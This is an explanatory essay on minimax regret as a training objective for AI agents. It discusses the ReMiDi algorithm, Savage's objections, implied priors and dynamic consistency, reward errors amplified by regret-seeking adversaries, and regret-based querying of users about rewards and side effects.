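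A designer who knows how often the goal is in each arm can remove the irreducible regret by merging the two T-mazes into one level, as with the two identical doors. The refinement has the advantage of not needing those frequencies, but it leaves the mouse's guess unchanged, so a mouse facing T-mazes with the goal on the left 80 percent of the time would still choose each arm half the time.

### The ReMiDi algorithm and its results

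ReMiDi, short for Refining Minimax Regret Distributions, is a training algorithm that approximates the staged method. It begins with standard regret-based training, which fills a store with high-regret levels. After a fixed number of steps, it treats this stage as converged and starts a second store, which excludes any level that the agent cannot tell apart from those in the first. ReMiDi uses one network for all stages and updates it only on the parts of each run that could not have occurred in an earlier store's levels. The full staged method might need as many stages as there are levels, but Beukman and colleagues use a small number, such as four.

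"Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design" compared ReMiDi with a standard regret-based method and with maximin training, using exact regret values for the regret-based methods. The simplest test was a one-step game in which the agent sees an observation and picks an action. When every level had its own observation, the standard method reached zero regret on all of them. When pairs of levels shared an observation, the standard method quickly reached the lowest achievable worst-case regret, then stopped improving on the other levels. ReMiDi reached the lowest achievable regret on every level.

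In the maze test, the adversary could propose T-mazes or ordinary mazes. The standard method trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary test mazes, while ReMiDi moved on to ordinary mazes and solved more of them. In another version, the adversary could blank out the agent's observations, and the standard method trained the agent almost entirely in that condition. The agent still solved many of the test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi's, so an agent can still be useful when its training stalls.

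The clearest result comes from a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. The agent receives 1 for the correct lever and −1 for a wrong one, and these rewards are ten times as large when the adversary hides the answer. Guessing the hidden lever earns about −9.7 on average, and the best possible return is 10, so the irreducible regret is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, regret can never exceed 2. ReMiDi and the standard method both found the hidden lever about 1.6 percent of the time, the rate for guessing. Both policies satisfy minimax regret, but only ReMiDi always chose correctly when the answer was visible. The standard method failed on those levels because it had almost never trained on them.

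The last test used simulated robots. In some levels the robot had to walk forward despite disturbances to its movements. In others it had to guess an arbitrary action, for a large reward or penalty. The table shows the average return after training for walking without disturbances.

| Robot | Standard regret-based training | Maximin training | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
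| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

These tests show that stalled learning can happen, but they give little evidence of how common it is, because Beukman and colleagues designed them to have high irreducible regret. They note that stalled learning has rarely been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. In some of those benchmarks, one policy can do well in every level. They also think that the inexact regret estimates in current methods make the problem less severe. If so, better estimates could make it worse, but the guarantee against proxy goals depends on an adversary that can find high regret.

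ReMiDi also has to check whether a given history could have occurred in the earlier levels. The program could compute this exactly in these small environments, but in a realistic setting, a designer would probably have to train another model to estimate it. Errors in that model could let later stages undo what the agent had learned earlier.

### When a missed gain counts as much as a harm

The opposite complaint is easiest to see in a choice between doing nothing and taking a gamble.

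| Option | Payoff, good state | Payoff, bad state | Lowest payoff | Regret, good state | Regret, bad state | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Gamble | 100 | −60 | −60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Suppose an agent can either do nothing or take a gamble that gains 100 in a good state and loses 60 in a bad one. An agent using maximin does nothing, because that avoids the possible loss. An agent using minimax regret gambles, because missing the gain would cause a regret of 100, while suffering the loss would cause a regret of only 60. Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, so this agent gambles however unlikely the good state is. An agent maximizing expected value gambles only if the probability of the good state is above 37.5 percent.

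If the harm is 1,000 instead of 60, doing nothing has the lower maximum regret. But a chooser who can randomize still gambles sometimes. If it gambles with probability q, its average regret is 100(1 − q) in the good state and 1,000q in the bad state. These are equal at q = 1/11, so the chooser gambles about 9 percent of the time. In general, for a possible gain b and a possible harm h, the chooser gambles with probability b/(b + h).

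| Harm in the bad state | Chance of gambling under minimax regret | Average loss in the bad state | Probability of the good state above which expected value gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 62.5% | 37.5 | 37.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 90.9 | 90.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 99.9 | 99.9% |

As the harm grows, the rule has the agent gamble less often, but the average loss in the bad state rises toward 100. The rule always allows an average loss almost as large as the gain the agent might miss.

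Savage gave an example of this in 1954. Someone offers an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. The possible gain and loss are equal, so under minimax regret you flip a fair coin to decide whether to accept. Yet Savage expected his readers to think a bet against obsolescence very sound.

Savage found the rule acceptable, roughly, when the lowest achievable worst regret is much smaller than the regret that other serious options could bring in states that are not too implausible. A chooser could then defend its decision by pointing out how little it could lose. Training in fully visible mazes meets this condition, because the lowest achievable worst regret is 0 and a corner-seeking mouse can have a regret of nearly 1. The gamble with a harm of 1,000 does not meet it. Doing nothing has a worst regret of 100, and the best mixture lowers this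 only to 90.9 while adding a 9 percent chance of losing 1,000 in the bad state.

### What kind of caution an aligned agent needs

Suppose a robot runs a network of pipes and can see which ones are corroded. Raising the pressure gains 100 if a pipe is sound and loses 1,000 if it is corroded, because it bursts. Minimax regret trains the robot to raise the pressure in sound pipes and leave corroded ones alone, which gives zero regret in both cases. Maximin permits that policy too, but it also permits a robot that never does anything, because no policy can earn more than 0 from a corroded pipe. In this case, minimax regret provides the caution needed against goal misgeneralization, and maximin does not, because only minimax regret requires the robot to do the right thing in rare levels as well as common ones.

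If the corrosion is hidden, minimax regret would train the robot to raise the pressure in 9 percent of pipes without knowing whether they are sound. Most people would not want a robot to do this when a burst could injure someone. Increasing the penalty for a burst makes bursts rarer, but as the table shows, it never lowers the average penalty. The designer could instead forbid the robot from raising the pressure when it cannot see the pipe's condition. The benchmark must then exclude that behavior too, for the same reason as with the mouse and the power cable. Otherwise, the robot will have a regret of 100 in every sound pipe it leaves alone.

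A third possibility is to let the robot inspect a pipe, which lowers its payoff by 5, and then raise the pressure only if the pipe is sound. Inspecting has a regret of 5 whether or not the pipe is sound, far below 90.9, and no mixture with the other options has a lower maximum regret. A robot trained with minimax regret will therefore inspect every pipe. A maximin robot would have no reason to inspect, because inspecting would lower its guaranteed payoff from 0 to −5, just as looking at a coin lowered the guarantee in Savage's example.

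Expected-value training teaches the robot to inspect if between 5 and 99.5 percent of the training pipes are sound. If 99.9 percent are sound, the robot does better on average by raising the pressure without looking, because occasional bursts reduce its average payoff less than inspecting every pipe would. That is the right policy as long as corroded pipes stay that rare. If the robot then moves to an older network where half the pipes are corroded, it loses 450 per pipe on average, while a robot trained by minimax regret gains 45.

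## The prior implied by minimax regret and the effect of new evidence

Minimax regret uses no probabilities, but for a fixed option set, there is usually a prior under which its choice also has the highest expected payoff. That prior comes from the decision problem, so it can change when the options change. It can also be a poor guide once the chooser has learned something new.

### A game against nature

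Decision theorists find this prior by treating the choice as a game against an opponent called Nature. Nature picks the state, the chooser picks an option without seeing the state, and both may randomize. Nature's gain is the chooser's regret. Regret-based training is a version of this game, with the adversary in Nature's place.

Suppose again that A yields 8 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, while B yields 2 and 4. If Nature picks state 1 with probability p, the average regret is 4(1 − p) for A and 6p for B. The chooser would pick the option with lower average regret, so Nature maximizes regret by making the two equal, at p = 0.4. The average regret is then 2.4 whatever the chooser does. The chooser can also keep average regret at 2.4 in either state by taking A 60 percent of the time, so neither side can do better by changing strategy.

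The least favorable prior puts probability 0.4 on state 1. Under it, A and B both have an expected payoff of 3.2, so the 60–40 mixture is as good as any other choice. But a Bayesian with this prior would do equally well by always taking A. The prior therefore doesn't explain the 60 percent, which comes from the need to stop Nature from gaining by changing p.

Lim and Park give the general argument. The best payoff available in a state does not depend on the choice, so for any fixed prior, minimizing average regret is the same as maximizing average payoff. At equilibrium the chooser minimizes average regret against Nature's distribution, and so also maximizes average payoff against it. The same argument applies to maximin if zero replaces the best available payoff.

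If an agent can observe the level and has a policy with no regret on any level, its expected regret is zero under every distribution Nature could choose. Every prior is then least favorable, and the policy is optimal under all of them. The difficulties with the implied prior therefore arise mainly when no policy can avoid regret on every level.

### How the option set changes the prior

Now add an option C′ that yields 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2. (The earlier option C lost 100 in state 1.)

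| Option | Payoff, state 1 | Payoff, state 2 | Regret, state 1 | Regret, state 2 | Expected payoff, p = 0.40 | Expected payoff, p = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| C′ | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

The average regret is now 10(1 − p) for A and 8p for C′. These are equal, at about 4.4, when p = 10/18 (about 0.56). B's regret is always 6, so the chooser drops B and takes A 44 percent of the time and C′ 56 percent.

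The implied probability of state 1 has risen from 0.40 to 0.56, although nobody has learned anything about the state. A Bayesian who started at 0.40 would keep that probability and choose C′ every time. No single prior makes both minimax regret choices optimal, because a mixture of A and B is optimal only at 0.40 and a mixture of A and C′ only at 0.56.

A new option doesn't always force such a change. When C was available, minimax regret always chose B, and any prior between about 0.06 and 0.40 supports that choice. The old prior is still in that range. Maximin can have the same problem. If the chooser can randomize, maximin's implied prior moves from 0.40 to 0.56 when C′ becomes available.

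The implied prior can also depend on the stakes. For the robot that cannot see whether a pipe is corroded, the least favorable prior makes raising the pressure break even, so the implied probability of a sound pipe is 90.9 percent if the loss from a burst is 1,000 and 99.9 percent if it is 100,000. These probabilities are absurd as beliefs because they rise with the damage a burst would do.

If the robot can inspect pipes, its policy of always inspecting is optimal whenever the probability that a pipe is sound is between 5 and 99.5 percent. The designer therefore hardly needs to worry about which prior minimax regret implies.

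### What the complete class theorem adds

Wald (1947) proved in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* that, under weak conditions, for every decision procedure there is one that is optimal under some prior and does at least as well in every state.

*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) describes the geometric idea behind the theorem. Each option is a point on a graph, with its payoff in state 1 on the horizontal axis and its payoff in state 2 on the vertical axis. A is at (8, 0), B is at (2, 4), and their mixtures lie on the line between them. Each prior gives a set of parallel lines, each connecting points with the same expected payoff. At p = 0.4 these lines run parallel to the line from A to B, so every mixture has the same expected payoff. With more options, the available points fill a region, and each point on its outer edge lies on a line, for some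 prior, that the region does not cross. The slope of that line gives the prior.

In a modern statement given in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), every admissible rule is, under standard conditions, either optimal for some prior or a limit of rules that are. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The prior may give some states no probability. The conditions can fail when the set of states is not compact, for example when an unknown quantity could be any real number. According to *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016), Wald had to widen the definition of a Bayes procedure in such cases. The training results on regret avoid this difficulty because they assume finitely many levels.

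Wald's complete class theorem makes it less impressive that minimax regret has an implied prior, because the choices of any rule that avoids plainly inferior options match those of some Bayesian in a single problem. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, points out that someone who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that violate expected utility theory and yet always choose as an expected-utility maximizer would. This holds even for Wald's own worst-case rule. An observer could distinguish such a person from a Bayesian only by comparing choices from different problems.

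### A consistent agent and an inconsistent designer

Training an agent usually means solving one problem, in which the designer fixes the levels, the reward and the policies the agent could learn, and training returns one policy. If that policy is the minimax regret solution, it is optimal under some prior over those levels, so its behavior on them can be consistent. If the designer then changes the set of policies the agent could learn and trains again, the second policy may be optimal only under a different prior. This inconsistency is between the designer's choices in different training runs, and the agent doesn't inherit it.

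A Bayesian can still call this a defect in the designer's method, and it can lower payoffs. Suppose a designer trains two agents whose payoffs depend on the same unknown state. The first can choose A or B, and the second can choose A, B or C′. The table compares training them separately with treating each pair of policies as one option.

| Method | First agent | Second agent | Total payoff, state 1 | Total payoff, state 2 |
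|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate minimax regret | A 60%, B 40% | A 44%, C′ 56% | 9.16 | 7.16 |
| Joint minimax regret | A always | A 22%, C′ 78% | 9.78 | 7.78 |

The totals are averages over the agents' random choices. Joint training does better by 0.62 in both states, so the separate policies are inferior as a pair, although neither is inferior by itself. A Bayesian designer could train the agents separately without this loss, provided both runs used the same prior and that prior gave each state some probability.

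Manski's reply would be to train the agents jointly, because he treats simultaneous choices as a single choice with several components and holds that advice should concern the actual problem. This works if one designer trains both agents at once. It is not possible for two companies that never communicate, or for a designer who trains the second agent years after the first.

Manski's broader reply is that consistency has little value by itself. He quotes Savage's aim "to police my own decisions for consistency" and finds little argument for it beyond Savage's discomfort at discovering a cycle in his own preferences. A designer with no credible prior could be consistent by choosing one arbitrarily and using it everywhere. If that prior gave state 1 a probability of 0.9, both agents would always take A, for a total of 16 in state 1 and 0 in state 2.

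Halpern and Leung show how much an arbitrary prior can matter. In their example, a robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes falls down some stairs and breaks either 1 cupcake or 10, depending on the height of the stairs.

| Option | Payoff, 1 broken | Payoff, 10 broken | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 |

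Checking has the highest expected payoff at even odds. If the probability of one broken cupcake is 51 percent, continuing has the highest expected payoff, and at 49 percent, going back does. A designer who knows nothing about the stairs has no reason to prefer one of these probabilities to another. The minimax regret choice is checking, which at least limits the possible shortfall.

The Bayesian objection therefore seems strongest when several decisions depend on the same unknown facts and the designers have some evidence about those facts. Without evidence, a shared prior keeps the decisions from working against each other but gives no assurance that they are good.

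### Evidence that arrives after the plan is made

A plan can specify in advance how to respond to every observation, but the chooser may no longer want to follow it after seeing the evidence. Decision theorists call a rule dynamically consistent if the chooser still finds the planned action optimal at that point.

*Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2020) shows how much the timing of a decision can matter. Investors who dislike unknown probabilities may refuse to trade over a wide range of prices if they know the price when they decide, which no expected-utility maximizer would do. If they must commit to limit orders before they know the price, all their behavior is compatible with maximizing expected utility.

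When new evidence arrives, a Bayesian's standard procedure is to update the prior and maximize expected payoff again, which always agrees with the original plan. Lim and Park explain why minimax regret has no natural counterpart to this procedure. Minimax regret in effect uses the set of all possible priors over the states. If the evidence could have occurred in every state, updating all of those priors produces the same set, so the chooser learns nothing. If the evidence rules out some states, the update is undefined for any prior that puts all its weight on them.

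An agent that reconsiders after seeing new evidence can do worse, as an example from Beukman and colleagues shows. The agent must bet $100 on which of two levels it is in, after seeing a signal that is right 99 percent of the time. Following the signal wins $98 on average, and an agent that knew the level would win $100, so this plan has a regret of $2 in both levels. If the agent instead waits for the signal and then applies minimax regret afresh, it bets at random because both levels are still possible, and its regret is $100.

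The alternative is to update the least favorable prior. Lim and Park prove that the planned action is optimal under the updated prior for any evidence the original prior allows. This justifies the plan formally, but the chooser may have no reason to believe the original prior, and the evidence may make it look ridiculous.

### Plans that a reasonable person would abandon

Lim and Park take their main example from Stoye. A trial assigns each of 1,100 patients to an old or a new treatment by a fair coin flip. The minimax regret rule counts successes with the new treatment plus failures with the old one, and adopts the new treatment if the count exceeds half the number of patients. Suppose 1,000 patients receive the old treatment and 550 recover, while 100 receive the new one and 99 recover. The count is 99 + 450 = 549, one less than half of 1,100, so the rule keeps the old treatment.

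The observed success rates are 55 and 99 percent, a difference of 44 percentage points with a standard error of about 2, and almost anyone who saw these results would switch. Lim and Park prove that every least favorable prior for this trial assumes a difference of the same fixed size, about 2.3 points. Such a prior gives every other size zero probability, so no evidence can shift it toward the observed 44 points.

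The example is extreme, because a fair coin would practically never assign 1,000 of 1,100 patients to one treatment. Lim and Park therefore also look at real data from a 2020 experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues. The experiment told about half of 500 Saudi men how many other men supported women working outside the home, and recorded whether they signed their wives up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who received the information signed up, compared with 1 of the 16 who did not. A standard one-sided test favors giving the information, with a p-value of 0.041. The minimax regret count is 7 + 15 = 22, one short of half the subgroup's 46 men, so the rule withholds it.

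The rule rarely conflicted with statistically significant results. Among 18,291 overlapping subgroups, it withheld information in only 3 where a test at the 5 percent level would have supported providing it, and in 21 at the 10 percent level. It went against the sign of the estimated effect more often, withholding information despite a positive estimate in 5.4 percent of subgroups and providing it despite a negative one in 3.0 percent. These disagreements arise when the two groups differ in size, so a designer who could make them exactly equal would avoid them.

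In the other main example, two studies estimate the effect of a policy, each with a standard error of 1. The true effect in the target population may differ from the effect in the first study's population by up to 2, and from the effect in the second's by up to 1. The minimax regret rule gives no weight to the first study and adopts the policy only if the second estimate is at least 0. If the estimates are 5 and −0.05, the rule rejects the policy, even though the first study suggests a benefit of at least 1.04 after subtracting 2 for the difference between populations and 1.96 for sampling error.

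### Consistent alternatives and their price

Lim and Park propose a version of minimax regret that avoids these conflicts. It needs two ingredients:

- a probability distribution over the data that the chooser might see
- for each possible dataset, a set of beliefs about the state that the chooser will use after seeing it, such as all beliefs that put the unknown effect inside a confidence interval

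For each dataset, the rule finds the action with the lowest worst-case expected regret over the corresponding set of beliefs. It scores the whole plan by averaging these worst cases over the distribution of data. The plan is consistent because its action for one dataset never depends on its action for another.

In the trial, the rule based on a confidence interval for the difference between the treatments is to adopt the new treatment if its estimated effect is positive. In the two-study example, the rule is to combine the intervals from both studies and adopt the policy if the midpoint of the combined interval is positive. With estimates of 5 and −0.05 and a critical value of 1.96, the combined interval runs from about 1.04 to 2.91, so the policy is adopted.

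The approach requires a belief about the data, which Lim and Park argue is less demanding than a full prior. A development economist may have a good idea of what results cash-transfer studies usually produce without being able to assign probabilities to every way a transfer could affect people. The belief also matters less than it seems to, because if every plan is available, the distribution over data does not affect the action chosen after any dataset possible under that distribution. The choice of confidence set can matter more than the choice of distribution.

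The consistent version may also have higher worst-case regret, because it makes different choices from the original rule, which has the lowest worst-case regret over all states. The guarantee against proxy goals depends on that minimum, so a designer who used the consistent version for a whole training run would need a new argument that training could not neglect a rare distinguishing level.

### Forgone options and new information

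The student who planned to study on the second day played instead because she had dropped a forgone option from the comparison, although she had learned nothing new. Keeping forgone options in the comparison prevents these reversals, and Halpern and Leung show that it is also necessary for preventing them. Suppose the chooser can either leave at once or stay and then pick between X and Y.

| Option | Payoff, state 1 | Payoff, state 2 | Largest regret, first problem | Largest regret, second problem |
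|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave (first problem) | 3 | 0 | 2 | n/a |
| Leave (second problem) | 0 | 3 | n/a | 2.1 |
| Stay, then X | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Stay, then Y | 2.1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The best plan ends with Y in the first problem and X in the second. The two problems are identical after the chooser stays, so anyone who ignores the lost chance to leave must make the same choice in both and depart from the best plan in one of them.

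Keeping forgone options in the comparison does not ensure consistency if the agent also learns something. In the $100 bet, the agent gives up no options before the signal arrives, but reconsidering raises its regret from 2 to 100. Halpern and Leung prove that the agent's set of beliefs must also satisfy a condition under which the regret of a plan can be computed separately for each thing the agent might learn. They cite a related result by Hayashi that if the comparison excludes forgone options, consistency requires the agent to act like a Bayesian at every step after the first.

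Their other proposal gives each hypothesis a weight and lowers the weight if the hypothesis made the evidence unlikely. Suppose a passerby tells the cupcake robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. That evidence had a probability of 0.90 if one cupcake broke and about 0.35 if ten did. If the two hypotheses started with equal weights, the weight of the ten-broken hypothesis is now about 0.39 times that of the one-broken hypothesis. The weighted regret of continuing falls from 10,000 to about 3,900, below the 4,999 for checking, so continuing is now the best of the three options. With enough observations from a stable source, the method approaches ordinary expected value.

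### Agents that learn during an episode

Many trained agents gather information as they act. A mouse may explore a maze before it finds the cheese, and a policy with memory can use all its past observations. Minimax regret training evaluates the whole policy, including how it responds to evidence. In the $100 bet, this training would teach the agent to follow the signal. The network then carries out that policy without solving a new minimax regret problem at each step, so the reversal doesn't occur.

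It could occur if a designer built an agent that planned during the episode by minimizing worst-case regret from its current position. Beukman and colleagues use the bet to show that this can break the guarantee for the whole episode. To preserve the guarantee, the agent would need to keep the original plan, or at least the original comparison.

The problem that Lim and Park identified remains even if the plan is followed. If the trained agent ran a trial during the episode, it might keep using the old treatment after 99 of 100 patients had recovered on the new one. A designer watching this would want to intervene. That might be right, but routinely overriding the policy whenever it looks odd would create a different policy, which was never scored in training.

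### Retraining after deployment

Retraining is closer to making a new plan. Neither Lim and Park nor Halpern and Leung discuss it, but their results suggest some precautions.

Suppose a mouse must choose between two identical doors, and training taught it to open each half the time. After deployment, the designer examines 1,000 rooms and finds that the cheese was behind the left door in 800. If the designer retrains by minimax regret on the same two levels, one with the cheese on the left and one with it on the right, the mouse will still open each door half the time, because both levels remain possible and minimax regret ignores how often each occurs.

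A designer could adapt Lim and Park's approach by using a confidence interval for the frequency, here about 77.5 to 82.5 percent. The left door is the better choice throughout that range, so the mouse should always open it. This raises its average return from 0.5 to about 0.8 if future rooms resemble the past ones. If they don't, the mouse may do worse than before. It seems sensible to use deployment data this way only for facts the agent cannot observe, and to keep ordinary minimax regret for the mazes it can see. Otherwise, the retrained mouse could again learn to run to the corner because the cheese had usually been there.

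A designer who retrains an agent must also decide which policies set the benchmark. Suppose the designer removes C′ from the option set after deployment because it is now forbidden. The minimax regret choice is always B if C′ stays in the benchmark, but returns to the 60–40 mixture of A and B if C′ is removed from the benchmark too. Halpern and Leung's result supports keeping the old benchmark while a single plan is still under way. But a retrained agent starts new episodes, so the designer has no unfinished plan to protect, and the current option set is the better benchmark, as it was for the mouse and the power cable.

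### Situations that the training levels never produce

The least favorable prior can give some levels zero probability, and the agent's behavior in those levels then has no effect on its expected value under that prior. In Beukman and colleagues' example, when the adversary settles on the two T-mazes, the ordinary mazes have zero probability, so nothing the mouse does in them changes its expected payoff under this prior.

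Minimax regret doesn't constrain the mouse's behavior in any situation that only an ordinary maze can produce, because the overall regret bound is too loose to matter there. Beukman and colleagues note that chance and the network's starting point typically determine which of the many minimax regret policies training finds.

Their level-perfect refinement, which repeats the game on the remaining levels, removes much of this freedom. By their Theorem 4.6, a refined policy agrees with a "perfect Bayesian" policy in every history that the refined policy could reach in any level. A perfect Bayesian policy acts optimally at every history under some belief about which level it is in, and it updates that belief by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

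The proof uses the adversary's distribution at each stage as the prior for histories that first occur at that stage. If another behavior did better from one of those histories onward, the agent could have responded better to that adversary, and the stage would not have been at equilibrium. The mouse's behavior in ordinary mazes must therefore be optimal under some belief about which ordinary maze it is in. These beliefs come from adversaries rather than evidence, and different stages can use different priors. The theorem guarantees that the agent responds sensibly to evidence within one training problem, but it doesn't make the designer's choices consistent across problems.

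The theorem also doesn't cover histories that the policy would never produce itself. If the mouse always turns right at the first junction, the theorem doesn't constrain what it would do after turning left. In the proof, Beukman and colleagues substitute reasonable behavior for these histories, which they can do because the change never affects the return in any level. In deployment, a motor fault or a person who briefly takes over the controls could put the agent in such a history. A designer who expects takeovers should include them in the training levels, so that the agent's behavior afterward counts toward its regret.

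## When the reward function is uncertain or wrong

Minimax regret protects whatever goal the designer rewards, even if the reward is faulty. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the unusual levels they call distinguishing, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases. They suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain there.

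### How an adversary can amplify a reward error

Suppose a camera detects when the mouse reaches the cheese, which earns a reward of 0.5 and ends the run. One maze in every 1,000 also contains a yellow sponge. The camera mistakes the sponge for a bigger piece of cheese and gives a reward of 1. The designer wants the mouse to ignore sponges. (This example is an inference from how the method works, not a reported experiment.)

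A mouse that always goes to the cheese loses only 0.0005 of average recorded return, so expected-value training may never change its behavior. But its recorded regret in sponge mazes is 0.5, so a regret-seeking adversary would keep choosing those mazes until the mouse learned to go to the sponge. With an optimization error of 0.01, the mouse must pick the sponge in at least 98 percent of its runs there to meet the minimax regret standard. Its true return in those mazes is then at most 0.01, out of a possible 0.5.

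Recorded regret is high both when the mouse has the wrong goal and when the reward is wrong. Expected-value training gives rare levels little weight, so it may not correct a wrong goal that shows up only in those levels, but it may also not teach the mouse a reward error that occurs only there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect regret-based training to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary will be better at finding or building rare levels with high regret. Such an adversary would presumably also be better at finding errors in the reward.

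Small errors do little harm. If the recorded return is within η of the true return for every policy and every level, a policy with recorded regret of at most ε has true regret of at most ε + 2η. This is because the best true return can be η higher than the best recorded return, and the policy's own true return can be η lower than recorded. Minimax regret therefore needs a reward that is nearly right in every level, while expected-value training needs one that is nearly right only on average to do well on its own training distribution. The camera's average error is at most 0.001, but its error in a sponge maze can be as large as 1.

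Some large errors don't mislead the mouse. If a fault adds 0.3 to every policy's return in a maze, regret stays the same. If the camera fails and every policy earns 0, regret is 0, so the adversary ignores the maze and the mouse learns nothing from it.

Regret-based training may also make errors easier to catch. A designer who inspected the adversary's store of high-regret levels would probably see many sponges, while a random sample of 100 training mazes would usually contain none.

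### Minimizing regret over possible rewards

A designer who is unsure which reward function is correct could choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all the reward functions that might be. The possible reward functions are then the states. An agent can often observe which level it is in, but not which reward function is correct. Usually no policy is best under all of them, so some regret is irreducible, and the objections about unchosen options and the implied prior apply again.

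The designer can reduce this regret by asking the user questions. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2009, developed a method for choosing them. A Markov decision process is a model of sequential choice in which each action brings a reward and leads to a new situation with some probability. They assume that the probabilities are known but that the user has given only a lower and an upper bound for each reward. Their method has four steps:

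1. The program finds the policy with the lowest worst-case regret against a short list of possible reward functions.
2. It searches all the reward functions within the bounds for the one that gives this policy the most regret.
3. It adds that reward function to the list and repeats the first two steps until the search finds nothing worse than the list already contains.
4. It asks the user whether one particular reward is above the midpoint of its bounds. The answer halves the interval, and the program starts again.

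The program asks about the reward with the highest score, which is the width of the reward's interval multiplied by how often the current policy, or the best policy under the worst-case reward function, collects it. Learning the value of a reward that neither policy ever collects won't reduce the regret.

Regan and Boutilier tested the method on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. On average, it needed fewer than 100 questions to bring worst-case regret to zero, at which point the policy was provably optimal. Yet about 68 percent of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. Always asking about the reward with the widest interval of possible values left only about 16 percent of the uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly.

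Another version of the method used maximin to choose policies and questions. After the first few questions, the regret version had better policies even by the maximin standard, because its questions were more useful. In a larger problem, where a program had to divide computing resources between two servers, the regret version's questions covered about 12 percent of the 900 unknown rewards, while the maximin version's covered about 68 percent.

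In these tests, simulated users answered every question correctly. A real user's mistake could exclude the true reward function, and the program might then report zero regret for a bad policy. Computation also limited the exact method to small problems. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) proves that a related problem, choosing questions in advance to minimize the worst-case regret of a recommendation, is generally NP-hard when the possible recommendations form a discrete set.

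### Asking permission for side effects

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) uses regret to choose which question to ask the user, but not to choose the policy. In its main example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The robot knows it may change some features of its environment, such as its own location, and must not change others. It doesn't know whether it is allowed to dirty the carpet, move boxes or open certain doors. It treats these uncertain changes as forbidden until the user permits them. Before it moves, it can ask one question about up to k features.

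The regret of a question is how much better the robot could have done by asking about different features, given what the user would in fact permit. Suppose k is 1 and the robot already knows a slow but safe route. Crossing the carpet would save 6 seconds, and opening a door would save 5. If the robot asks about the carpet, the maximum regret is 5, when the user would permit only the door. If it asks about the door, the maximum regret is 6, when the user would permit only the carpet. Under minimax regret, the robot therefore asks about the carpet.

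The number of possible questions grows quickly with the number of features. The algorithm first discards any feature the robot would leave unchanged no matter what the user permitted. It then takes a trial question and finds the policy the robot would most regret being unable to use. It adds the features changed by that policy to a pool, considers further questions drawn from the pool, and stops when the pool no longer grows. Zhang and colleagues proved that this procedure finds a minimax regret question.

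In 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets, the algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and took much less time when the robot could ask about more carpets. Its advantage over a greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten mattered. In tests that assigned a probability to the user's permission, the algorithm still had lower average regret than the greedy method unless that probability was close to 0 or 1.

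This robot never makes a forbidden change, however much time it could save. The robot that couldn't see corrosion, which was trained with minimax regret, learned to raise the pressure in 9 percent of pipes. It seems good for an aligned agent to combine the two methods, using a strict rule to prevent harm and minimax regret to choose which questions to ask. But the rule protects only the features the designer listed, so it wouldn't protect sponges if the designer forgot about them.

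The robot also needs to know a safe route at the start. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by the same group, drops this requirement. Its method is designed to minimize the expected number of questions the robot must ask to find a safe policy or prove that none exists.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, take a Bayesian approach to the same doubt. They treat the reward function that a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants. Their main assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior in the environments they have in mind:

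P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return from the behavior that the written reward produces in the training environment)

A higher β means a more reliable designer. Combining this formula with a prior over true rewards gives each possible true reward a probability.

Suppose a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and staying off the grass, but forgets that the robot might encounter lava. The training environment has no lava, so a true reward that penalizes lava would have led to the same training behavior as one that ignores it. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about whether the true reward penalizes lava, and the robot remains uncertain.

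If the robot maximized its expected reward, it would in effect be using the average of the possible reward functions, however much they disagreed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sampled reward functions from the distribution and used maximin over the sample. On test maps where 5 percent of the terrain was lava, this robot crossed lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. Avoiding lava was harder when the designer based the reward on a terrain classifier that had never seen lava, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

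A maximin robot also avoids unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a pot of gold. A minimax regret robot would sometimes cross unfamiliar terrain, which is a gamble like raising the pressure in a pipe that might be corroded. Asking the designer would be better, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be essential.

In the sponge example, inverse reward design would help if the designer had tested the reward only in mazes without sponges, because the mouse would then doubt the reward for reaching one. But if those mazes also all had the cheese in the corner, a reward for reaching the corner would have produced the same behavior, so the mouse would also doubt the correct reward for reaching cheese elsewhere. Minimax regret needs that reward to correct a corner-seeking mouse.

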